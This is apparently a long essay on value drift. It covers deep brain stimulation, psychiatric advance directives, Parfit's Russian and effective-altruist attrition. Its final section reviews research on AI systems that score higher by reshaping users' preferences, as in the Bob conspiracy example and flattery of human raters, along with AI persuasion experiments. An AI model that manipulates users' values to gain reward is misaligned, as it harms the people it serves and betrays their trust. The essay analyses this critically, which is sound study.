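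Doctors can't always avoid a conflict by asking a patient with the stimulator on and again with it off. Suppose the man had chosen the nursing home when it was off, but begged to keep the current whenever it was on. His doctors would still have needed a reason to prefer one answer. They could appeal to competence, which is a better reason than which set of values came first. Mania commonly makes people overconfident and careless of consequences, so while manic he would have been worse at judging either life, including the one he wanted.

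Doctors could also turn the stimulator down again later, say after the man had spent six months in hospital, and ask whether he regretted his choice. But he might refuse to let them, and they would then have to override his present wishes just to learn what he would say when competent. It would make sense to agree on regular checks before turning the device back on.

### How often stimulation changes people

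A single case is weak evidence of what usually happens. In 2006 Yasin Temel and colleagues reviewed studies of about 1,400 patients who had received stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease. About 4% had developed mania or a milder form of it, and researchers had reported personality changes in fewer than 0.5%.

Patients report change far more often in interviews. In another study from 2006, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 patients before and after surgery, and 19 described feeling unfamiliar with themselves afterwards. In a German study from 2015, 6 of 27 patients thought their personality had changed, as did 10 of the 23 carers asked. Surgical teams may miss changes they don't ask about, which would explain some of the gap. But feeling strange when a long disability suddenly eases is also different from acquiring a new personality. A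 man who has depended on his wife for a decade may feel unlike himself simply because he can now go out alone.

Even when a patient's motives really do change after deep brain stimulation, the stimulation may not be the cause. Parkinson's disease can cause apathy, and the drugs for it can cause compulsive gambling. Patients often take less of these drugs after surgery, so their motives may change for that reason. Cyron (2016), in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, describes the results on psychiatric effects as ambiguous, though large studies from experienced centres tend to find milder effects. A 2024 review, *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, lists mania among the most common disorders after treatment but describes these effects as still poorly understood. It also cites some evidence that patients gain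 better control of their impulses.

Frederic Gilbert and colleagues went further in 2018 and called the ethical debate about stimulation and personality a "bubble". After searching more than 1,500 articles, they found many theoretical discussions of changes to personality and identity, but very few first-hand studies of whether these changes happen. They still considered such changes a serious concern for the patients who report them. Mania after stimulation is well documented, but nobody has good figures for how often stimulation changes what people value. To get those figures, researchers would have to measure patients' values before surgery and at several points afterwards, and compare the results with those of similar patients who had only medication.

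### Directives for an illness that comes and goes

The Parkinson's patient had lived in both states before he chose between them. The Dutch woman had seen dementia only in her mother, and nobody recovers from advanced dementia to say whether an earlier directive was right. People with bipolar disorder are more like the Parkinson's patient, because many recover between episodes and can remember something of what they wanted while ill.

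While they are well, some patients write psychiatric advance directives, which set out how they want to be treated in a crisis. A "Ulysses contract" is a stronger version, in which the patient tells doctors to treat her even if she refuses at the time. It is named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore his pleas to be released. A woman who stops sleeping and spends her savings whenever she is manic might ask her psychiatrist to admit her to hospital after three nights without sleep. Healthy people also make commitments that bind them later, but they usually expect to remain competent.

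The rule gives priority to her earlier values, as Dworkin's does, but it avoids Dresser's main objection. If the woman finds after her first admission that hospital was worse than the episode, she can rewrite the contract before the next one. Her approval after recovering is also fairly good evidence that the contract served her, since treatment has usually restored her old values rather than given her new ones. Her approval is weaker evidence if she wrote the contract under pressure from her family or doctors, because they may still be pressuring her when she reviews it.

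In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder supported binding directives of this kind, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. When researchers surveyed patients in five American cities in 2006, only 4% to 13%, depending on the city, had written any psychiatric directive, although most said they would want one if someone helped them.

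Help of this kind may also prevent forced treatment. Aurélie Tinland and colleagues ran a randomised trial in France with 394 people who had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related condition. Peer workers, who had experienced mental illness themselves, offered some of the participants help with writing a directive. Over the following year, 27% of those offered help were admitted to hospital against their will, compared with 40% of the others. But patients mostly used these directives to state what they wanted in a crisis, such as which drugs to avoid and whom to call. The trial is therefore good evidence for asking people about their values while they are well, but much weaker evidence on whether doctors should enforce those values on someone who is refusing treatment.

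## Committed donors who stop giving

Some healthy people also try to bind their later selves, because they expect to lose their ideals while their judgment stays sound. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, whatever he says later. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and regard the man asking her to revoke the document as only his "corrupted later self".

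### What the wife owes her husband

In middle age the husband has lost his ideals. He asks his wife to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to them, whatever the promise was. Parfit compares the husband to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. A woman who has promised never to give her friend cigarettes may refuse when he begs for one, but only because addiction clouds his judgment, and the husband's judgment is not clouded.

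So the wife can consider herself bound only if the man asking is in some sense not the man she made the promise to. Parfit thinks she can plausibly believe this. In his view, a person's identity over time consists only of connections such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits. These weaken over the decades, and after a large enough change it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife loves the young socialist she married, and to her, the promise is like one she made to a friend who has since died, in that nobody can now release her from it.

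Beck (1989) objects in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit also thinks people cannot make promises on behalf of their later selves. If the middle-aged husband counts as someone else, the young man had no right to sign away his inheritance. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so her later self may not be bound by her younger self's promise. Beck also suggests that if the husband's loss of his ideals amounts to his death, his wife is now his widow and the document no longer gives her any say.

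Beck's point about the inheritance seems right, but it depends on the young man not owning the land yet. If he had inherited at 25 and given the estates away that year, his older self would have had nothing to reclaim, however much he regretted it. People give away their own property all the time without asking what they will think of the gift at fifty. Giving away what a later self will inherit or earn is harder to justify.

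The young man might also wonder why his present ideals should count for more than his future ones. Pettigrew's weighted average would give both some weight. Parfit disagrees, at least for ideals that can be better or worse justified, because on his view it makes no sense to give equal weight to an ideal you consider worthless. If the young man thought his older self would be wiser, and knew what that self would conclude, he would in effect have changed his mind already.

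Parfit also took seriously the opposite worry, that it is arrogant to assume one's present views are right. But anyone who shares this worry should listen to every well-informed and rational person, not only to his future self. A young Russian with doubts about socialism would do better to argue with a thoughtful conservative than to guess what he will think at fifty.

### How many effective altruists leave

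Effective altruists often use "value drift" narrowly to mean losing altruistic motivation, which is a practical concern for their movement. Joey Savoie collected some of the first data on this, covering 38 people he had met during his first year in the movement.

He divided them into two groups by how important altruism was in their lives, using donations as a rough label. A "50% donor" might give away half her income, or work long hours for a charity and make most of her decisions with altruism in mind. After five years, 9 of the 16 people in the 50% group and 8 of the 22 in the 10% group were still about as committed. Of the 7 in the 50% group who had become less committed, about three quarters had moved to the 10% level, so only about 2 of the 16 had stopped altogether. Most of the people he spoke to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

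Savoie knew these people and had kept in touch with them. He suspects that he drifts apart from those who leave, so the true losses may have been larger. The groups were so small that the difference between the larger and smaller donors could easily be due to chance.

Other groups lost far fewer people. Of the 69 people on the attendance list of a 2014 weekend retreat, about 10 had dropped out six years later. Only 1 of the 24 speakers had left, compared with about 9 of the other 45. The movement's general survey points to greater losses among people with looser ties. About 1,500 people completed it in 2014, but only 885 of those who completed it in 2018 had joined by 2014. That would mean a loss of about 40% in four years, although some people probably just skipped the later survey.

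Having friends and colleagues in the movement may explain the difference, since 20 of the 24 speakers were working for effective altruist organisations by 2020. But committed people are also more likely to seek out such jobs and friends, the same selection problem as with the Bennington graduates' husbands. A speaker who had privately lost interest but stayed for the salary would also have counted as involved.

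Long-term forecasts depend heavily on whether people become less likely to leave as time passes. Suppose that 10% of a very committed group leave in the first five years, 7% of the remainder in the next five, and 15% of those still left over the following twenty. The share who stay for all thirty years is

0.90 × 0.93 × 0.85 ≈ 0.71,

or about 71%. If 10% left in every five-year period, only 53% would remain. If Savoie's overall losses continued at the same rate, fewer than 1% would. The first set of rates is an informed guess from 2020, when most of the movement's members were under 35, so nobody had much evidence about what they would do in middle age.

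Jurczyk interviewed 17 members of the movement for *Value Drift in the Effective Altruism Movement* and identified six things that might prevent drift: having friends who share one's values, having no strong competing commitments (such as a family or a different cause), acting on one's values continuously, being open to new ways of pursuing them, living in a way one can sustain, and having certain personality traits. The participants had volunteered and were more involved than most members, so these are mainly ideas about what keeps committed people committed. Without comparable interviews with people who left, we can't tell whether they had fewer friends in the movement or whether chance made the difference.

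The participants worried most about drift in the world's population, less about drift in their own movement, and least about drift in themselves. Some of them may have been right to be confident in themselves, but by their own account, Savoie's acquaintances had also been confident before about half of them cut back.

### Reporting, giving and caring

The largest set of figures comes from Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities for life. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that about 59% of pledgers recorded a donation in their first year, and only about 30% did so five years later. He modelled the percentage who record a donation *t* years after the first as

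27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52^*t*.

This gives 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five, with very little decline after that. The average gift among those who kept recording stayed about the same. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that attrition was faster than this earlier work suggested, but that the people who stayed gave more over time.

These figures measure reporting, which the pledge does not require. Several readers of *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, a blog post that charted earlier figures, commented that they still gave but had stopped reporting. One had barely reported anything in ten years of keeping the pledge. Another now preferred giving to unusual one-off causes over registered charities, and these gifts did not always add up to 10%.

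Whitfield tried to find out how common such people are. Only about 10% of the pledgers who had recorded no donations in 2023 answered a first survey, but 28 of the 48 who did had given to highly effective charities that year. His team then contacted 50 of those who had not replied. The six who reported an amount all said they had donated nothing, though two others thought they had given something.

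About 35% of people who had pledged before 2023 recorded a gift that year, but the total share who gave depends heavily on how many of those who ignored the first survey did. If hardly any did, the total is about 40%, which is Whitfield's estimate. If they gave as often as the people who answered, it is about 73%. The lower figure is probably closer, because someone who has broken a pledge has more reason to ignore a survey about it, but it relies on very few answers. Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026) describes the organisation's evidence that many pledgers with no recorded gift are not meeting the pledge as weak, and its evidence that many are meeting it as even weaker.

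People can also stop giving and still care. Most of those who answered Whitfield's second survey said they meant to give in future or had too little income in 2023. Whitfield warns that people who still intend to keep the pledge were probably more willing to reply, so some of those who didn't reply may have abandoned it.

In the discussion of Savoie's figures, a mother wrote that effective altruists kept assuming she no longer cared about her impact, although nobody asked her child's father whether he wanted to stay at home. News of jobs and projects often spread informally, so this assumption may have caused her to miss opportunities to contribute. She could then have become less active, which would have seemed to confirm that her values had changed.

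Someone who leaves the movement may still hold the same values. A couple of Jurczyk's participants said they might leave if the movement's values drifted, according to *The EA movement's values are drifting. You're allowed to stay*, a later post about the same research.

### A changed mind or a weaker will

Savoie responded to such criticism by distinguishing changes in fundamental ethical views from changes in action. Suppose four people stop giving a tenth of their income to buy malaria nets. Daniel has lost his job. Ruth still thinks she ought to give, but keeps spending the money on her kitchen. Omar has thought hard about his obligations and decided that his disabled brother has a stronger claim on him than strangers do. Clare moved to another city, lost touch with the friends who used to talk about poverty, and gradually stopped thinking about it.

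All four would look the same in Giving What We Can's records, but only Omar and perhaps Clare have changed their values. Omar's is a reflective change, and Clare's is drift unless she would accept it after thinking it over. People can also lose an enthusiasm without changing their minds, as Parfit did. From the age of 7 to 24, he wanted above all to be a poet. He later lost the desire completely, without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile.

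Real cases are often less clear than these. Ruth might tire of feeling guilty and find an argument that charity begins at home. She would then have changed her mind, but because she wanted a new kitchen, she would have found an argument like this whether or not it was sound. Omar might worry that he has done the same. He could check by asking whether the argument convinced him before it saved him any money, and whether he is spending that money on his brother.

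Changes in behavior can also cause changes in values. Another participant in the discussion of Savoie's figures thought that people usually stop acting on their values before they stop holding them. If so, Daniel's unemployment could eventually make him care less, even though it did not change his values at first.

### The case for letting values drift

Some people think that nobody should try to prevent value drift. They see a value as a habit of judging certain kinds of action to be good, rather than a possession. On this view, conditions in people's lives caused them to value effective altruism, and if those conditions change, their values may as well change too. They consider wanting to prevent this to be only attachment to one's present values and fear of change. They also argue that effective altruists would object if racists arranged incentives to keep one another racist, so effective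 altruists should not do the same for their own beliefs.

Critics reply, much as Hayek did to Galbraith, that conditions cause every value, including a dislike of cruelty, so the fact that conditions caused a value can't show whether to keep it. A defender might accept this and say that minds adapt to their conditions. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that people should let their values change. A person's efforts to stay generous are also among the conditions that shape her later values, so making those efforts is consistent with how values work.

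A donor can also resist drift for reasons other than fear. If Clare wants fewer children to die of malaria, she has a reason to want her later self to keep buying nets, because the children will need them whether or not she still cares. She could have this reason without any attachment to her present character.

The comparison with racists is more persuasive as an objection to certain methods of resisting drift. A group that hid criticism from its members or cut off anyone who had doubts would keep them loyal whether or not its views were right. A friend who asks Clare why she has stopped giving doesn't do this, because Clare can answer. People can therefore resist drift while staying open to argument, depending on the methods they use.

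### Commitments that bind a later self

Savoie recommended several precommitments, or steps that limit what a person can do later. One is to put money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants to charities but can't take the money back. A donor who is unsure where to give can then wait without the risk of spending the savings on a fancier wedding or a bigger house. The fund commits her to giving the money to charity but lets her change her mind about which charity is best. This fits Jurczyk's conclusion that people can be fairly confident in their most abstract values, such as caring about the world, but less so in concrete ones, such as backing a particular programme.

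Such a fund also largely avoids Beck's objection, because the donor gives away money she already has, whereas a lifetime pledge covers money her later self will earn. A pledger can stop whenever she likes, with some guilt, but a donor can't take money back from the fund. A pledge may therefore not keep Ruth giving, while a fund would prevent Omar from spending his old savings on his brother.

Pledges may still have an effect even though recorded donations fall, since some people might have given even less without pledging. Whitfield estimates from surveys that about a third of recorded pledge donations would not have happened without Giving What We Can. But people find it hard to say what they would otherwise have done, and the estimate covers all of the organisation's influence, not just the effect of making a pledge.

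Giving What We Can reports that people who tried a temporary pledge before taking the lifetime one were much more likely than the average pledger to keep it. They may have formed the habit of giving during the trial. The trial may also have let people who disliked giving find this out before they promised anything for life. Either would be a good reason to start with a trial.

Savoie also suggested choosing qualifications and jobs that make it harder to leave for less altruistic work, for example by taking a degree in development economics instead of general economics. He compared this to keeping only healthy food in the house. But a 40-year-old can't change careers as easily as she can buy different food. If she comes to think that her cause was mistaken, or needs a higher salary to look after a relative, she will have fewer other jobs to choose from.

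Choosing like-minded friends is a gentler kind of precommitment, and judging by the retreat figures, it may be effective. It would probably have helped Clare. But friends can preserve a person's commitment by reminding her of her reasons or by making it embarrassing to question them, and she may not notice which they are doing. It would help to keep some friends who give generously for quite different reasons, or who think she is wrong.

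All these devices protect a person's earlier values, which may be the mistaken ones. A young man who joined a violent revolutionary group could also sign away his inheritance, choose friends who shared his views, and make his wife promise to ignore his doubts. So precommitment is easier to justify when a person expects to face temptation, as Ruth does, than when she expects to learn something. A rule that made donors wait a year before cancelling a pledge, and first explain their reasons to someone who still gives, would probably stop more people like Ruth than like Omar.

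Parfit's young Russian asked his wife not to revoke the document giving his land to the peasants, whatever he later said. He could instead have asked her to refuse if he had merely come to enjoy being rich, but to agree if he gave her a reason that would have troubled him at 25. If he learned, for example, that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year, she could revoke the document without betraying the man she married.

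## AI systems that change the preferences they are built to satisfy

The wife of Parfit's young Russian had to choose between the values her husband held at 25 and those he held in middle age. Designers of AI assistants have a similar problem, because a user's values may change over years of using the same assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food.

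An assistant might cause Alice's change of mind, whereas the Russian's wife did not cause her husband's. Suppose its developers trained it to keep Alice as satisfied as possible. Daily reminders about vegetables would annoy her, and soothing her worries about her health might please her more. After a few months, she could be eating badly without any guilt. She would be truly satisfied, but the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

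A system that is rewarded for satisfying people's preferences can serve the preferences they already have or change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. In Parfit's example, someone does the second deliberately by offering people a free addictive drug. An AI system could end up doing the same without anyone planning it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour increases the reward.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

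Developers often set a system's goal with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Training then adjusts the system to maximize its total score over a series of steps. Usually there is one reward function and it stays fixed. In the model Carroll and colleagues propose, a person can be in one of several states of mind, each with its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. These states include beliefs and moods as well as values, because current methods for learning what people want can't separate them cleanly.

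Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him keep or return to his original views. Bob rates these actions differently depending on his state of mind:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | +10 | −100 |
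| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by the views Bob holds at that moment. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy content every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because Bob hates the first exposure and enjoys the other two. Over two steps, showing the content scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over *n* steps, showing the content scores 100*n* − 200 and doing nothing scores 10*n*, so showing the content scores higher whenever *n* is 3 or more.

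Bob could protect himself only for a while by rating the first exposure at −1,000 to reflect how bad becoming a conspiracy theorist would be for him. From the thirteenth step, influencing him would again score higher than leaving him alone. Bob would have to keep lowering his rating as the series got longer, and the converted Bob could respond by raising his own. Carroll and colleagues point out that this could go on forever. It also raises Pettigrew's problem of whether two selves use the same scale.

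Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for cases where a person can have two sets of values and a change from the first to the second is permanent. If the average score per step is higher after the change than it could be without the change, the best-scoring behaviour over a long enough period always includes changing the person's values.

A system that planned only one or two steps ahead would not influence Bob's preferences, but it would make other mistakes. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user distrust later recommendations. A system that ignored this later effect would always serve clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer planning periods. No single planning period prevents both kinds of bad influence.

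### The same numbers with a happier story

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues reuse the numbers from Bob's example for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100.

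Many people who object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so a formula that uses only the numbers can't rule out converting Bob without also ruling out nudging Diana.

A critic could say that the numbers leave out what distinguishes the cases, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are mostly false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant for a system that deals with millions of people and every kind of subject. Pettigrew's weighted average also left out what distinguishes the cases when applied to becoming a vampire.

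### Whose values should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system when a person's values can change:

| Objective | Whose values count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards changing people into ones who are easier to satisfy, like Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in a single step |
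| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks those values in, or pursues them after the person has come to hate the result |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their values, and can still cause bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Rules out helpful influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
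| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

Proposals to follow the values people would have after ideal reflection are a kind of privileged reward.

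Existing methods roughly match several of these objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to optimizing real-time reward. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles optimizing final reward, since an answer may flatter or mislead the raters before they judge it.

Scoring a system by a user's initial values appears to remove its incentive to change them, but it can also hold the user to those values. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers find out what he wants, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he somehow recovered his old views, it would convert him back. Asking him again every month might not help, because as a conspiracy theorist he would say that he wants to stay as he is. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot for Charlie, who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking when he signs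 up. The chatbot might encourage them even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

An assistant scored by a person's initial values can also push him into a life he would dislike. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate each further step at −10. An assistant scored by his initial values would make him a poet anyway and keep encouraging him for as long as it could. Scoring it by the values he would have had without the assistant gives the same result, since he would have kept his ambition.

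ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. It requires the system's behaviour to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values the person could come to have. If several behaviours pass, the system must choose one for which every alternative that is better by one set of values is worse by another. A maths tutor might pass if the pupil would prefer lessons to no lessons both when they only want to get through the exam and after they have come to love maths.

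In Bob's case, only inaction passes the rule, because by his original values each exposure to conspiracy content is 110 points worse than doing nothing. The rule prevents the trainer from nudging Diana for the same reason. It is especially restrictive for persuasive systems, because any set of values a system could produce, however strange, can rule out an action. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that in practice the rule would probably recommend inaction much of the time. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. Even inaction doesn't guarantee that Bob keeps his values, since his brother-in-law may send him the same videos.

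### How much AI has changed people's opinions

These examples are imaginary, so they can't show how much AI systems change real people. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea, mostly by having an AI push people toward a view and then surveying them.

AI tools can influence people without seeming to argue. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants wrote about social issues while an AI autocomplete suggested text that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the task, participants' views had moved toward the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at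 about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. It also reports that people shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text, and that warning them about bias made little difference.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), which analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions, suggests how this might happen. People who write with such a tool spend less effort searching their memory for ideas and more effort evaluating the AI's. For example, someone who might have remembered a wrongful conviction instead decides whether she agrees with the AI's sentence about deterrence.

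*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared openly persuasive AI with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political, those who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points further toward the persuader's side, and those who talked to a persuasive AI moved about 13 points further. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

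The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them did not help significantly. But when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, so its advantage apparently came from supplying more information faster. This suggests the AI mainly changed what people believed about each policy, although new facts can also lead people to care about something they had ignored.

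Persuasion also changes what people do. In the same research, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the conversations that most increased support for a petition were not generally the ones that most changed behaviour. A study that measures only attitudes could therefore miss an effect on behaviour or overstate it.

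Much of the change in opinion fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from one, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 American Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot, discussing either how Republicans think about the environment or cats and dogs. A week later, those who had discussed Republicans felt slightly warmer toward them, by about 15% of a standard deviation. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), all but one of the differences between groups had disappeared by the second survey. But people in most of these experiments had only one or two conversations, while many people use a chatbot every day.

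### Whether values changed too

Only one of these studies was designed to change moral values, and it was small. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with one that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

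When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The further change over the two weeks was not statistically significant, but the effect had not faded. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice that one was trying to persuade them.

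However, the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people repeat them, even without a chatbot. The other four scenarios are a weak check on this because their average rating was already close to the middle, so any drift from above and below would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled this explanation out. The size of that drift still matters, given how often people reversed their choices in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues.

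Even if the chatbot caused the whole change, people may have changed their minds about the cases without changing their values. Someone might judge the manager less harshly after the chatbot suggests that the relative needs a second chance, while caring about fairness as much as before. The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offenders. AI can change opinions, and it may change judgments of particular cases for at least two weeks, but these experiments don't show that it changes what people care about for its own sake.

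They also don't show that AI systems will change people to score better, because the researchers told the systems which way to push. Older research on social media studied products that companies had already released. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised experiment before the 2018 American elections in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. The experiment could not separate the effects of Facebook's ranking system from those of its users. To test Bob's case directly, researchers would need to train similar systems for different goals and follow their users' values for months.

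### Ammann's three jazz lovers

Since Bob and Diana cannot be distinguished by the numbers, Nora Ammann, whose work Carroll and colleagues cite, looks at how a change happens. She asks how much the person directed the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects his friend has found something in the music that he is missing. He spends weeks listening to jazz and gradually comes to enjoy it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed.

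Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate because he is one of Callard's aspirants and could have stopped at any time. Elsa's is not legitimate, and Finley's is somewhere in between. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, and the company that chose the videos was mainly interested in revenue. Such platforms can also become compulsive, which makes it harder to stop watching. But nobody put Finley under the kind of pressure that Elsa faced.

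This test gives a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently if, for example, Diana installed the trainer because she wanted to exercise more, while Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. But the ability to stop is less protection than it seems, because Bob could close the app at any time but no longer wants to after the first exposure. The test would have to cover whether the process itself weakens a person's willingness to stop, though good processes, such as becoming a parent, can do that too. Ammann presents the test as a starting point and wants to check it against parenting and education.

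### Standards for a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption that AI should aim to satisfy preferences. They criticise four common ideas: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that a rational agent maximises expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often for a particular situation. When those preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what satisfying them would mean.

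They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A narrow tool would follow standards for its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. We already judge people this way. If a secretary talked her employer into caring less about his work so that he would be easier to please, we could call her a bad secretary without working out whether his earlier or later preferences should count for more.

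This is a better description of how people help one another than any of the eight objectives. But the standards would still have to specify when an assistant may change someone. Some people would want a good assistant to nudge Diana, and others would call that nagging. AI may also influence the people who negotiate the standards. If most of them had grown up with assistants that nudged them, they might approve of nudging for the same reason people raised under a regime approve of that regime.

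### Limits on the amount and speed of influence

Kanwal and Tran think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so they propose limiting how much and how fast. Their rule compares the preferences a person would be expected to have at each time with the system and under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Call the distance between the two at time *t* Δ(*t*). The system must satisfy two conditions:

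Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step.

*B* limits the total influence, and δ is supposed to limit its speed.

Suppose Finley's interest in jazz, on a scale from 0 to 10, would stay at 2 without the recommendations. If the videos raise it to 3, 4, 5 and then 6 over four weeks, the distances from 2 are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. If the interest jumps to 6 in the first week and stays there, each distance is 4, and the total is 16. With *B* set at 12 and δ at 4, the rule permits the gradual change and forbids the sudden one.

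The formula adds up the distance at every step, so a rise of just one point that lasted a year would use up 52 points, even if Finley saw no more videos after the first week. A mild, lasting interest could therefore fail even when a brief obsession would pass. The second condition also limits how far a person is from the baseline at any moment, which is not quite the same as limiting how fast she changes. Limits on new influence in each period would fit the stated aim better.

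The choice of baseline matters just as much. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system it might be a human tutor, who also changes pupils. They acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences are already heading toward addiction or violence, because the rule would then stop a system that could help from doing so. They present the scheme as a sketch and leave open how to measure preferences and how high to set the limits.

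Another of their conditions may be more useful in Bob's case. It requires that a system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, where those beliefs affect what they want. A system that promoted conspiracy theories would usually fail this condition, and one that nudged people to exercise would not, so the condition can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. It wouldn't help Derek, who might have no false beliefs about poetry. It would also be hard to enforce against a chatbot that told people only true things but chose the ones that favoured one side.

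### When AI keeps values from changing

A system that never influenced anyone could still do harm, because people sometimes have good reason to change. Ammann argues that blocking legitimate change is wrong in itself. A society that kept people from pursuits that might change them would be authoritarian even if it satisfied all their present values. Anyone who wants to be free to revise her own life has reason to protect that freedom for others. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that holding people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change.

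AI could cause this harm without forbidding anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people state a value in simple, explicit terms and then stop noticing what the statement leaves out. A school that measures success by grades may gradually pay less attention to curiosity. A manager who reads job applications might be struck by one that meets none of her criteria and realise that she has been looking for the wrong kind of person. If an AI system screened applications by those criteria, it would reject that one before she saw it, and she would not discover her mistake.

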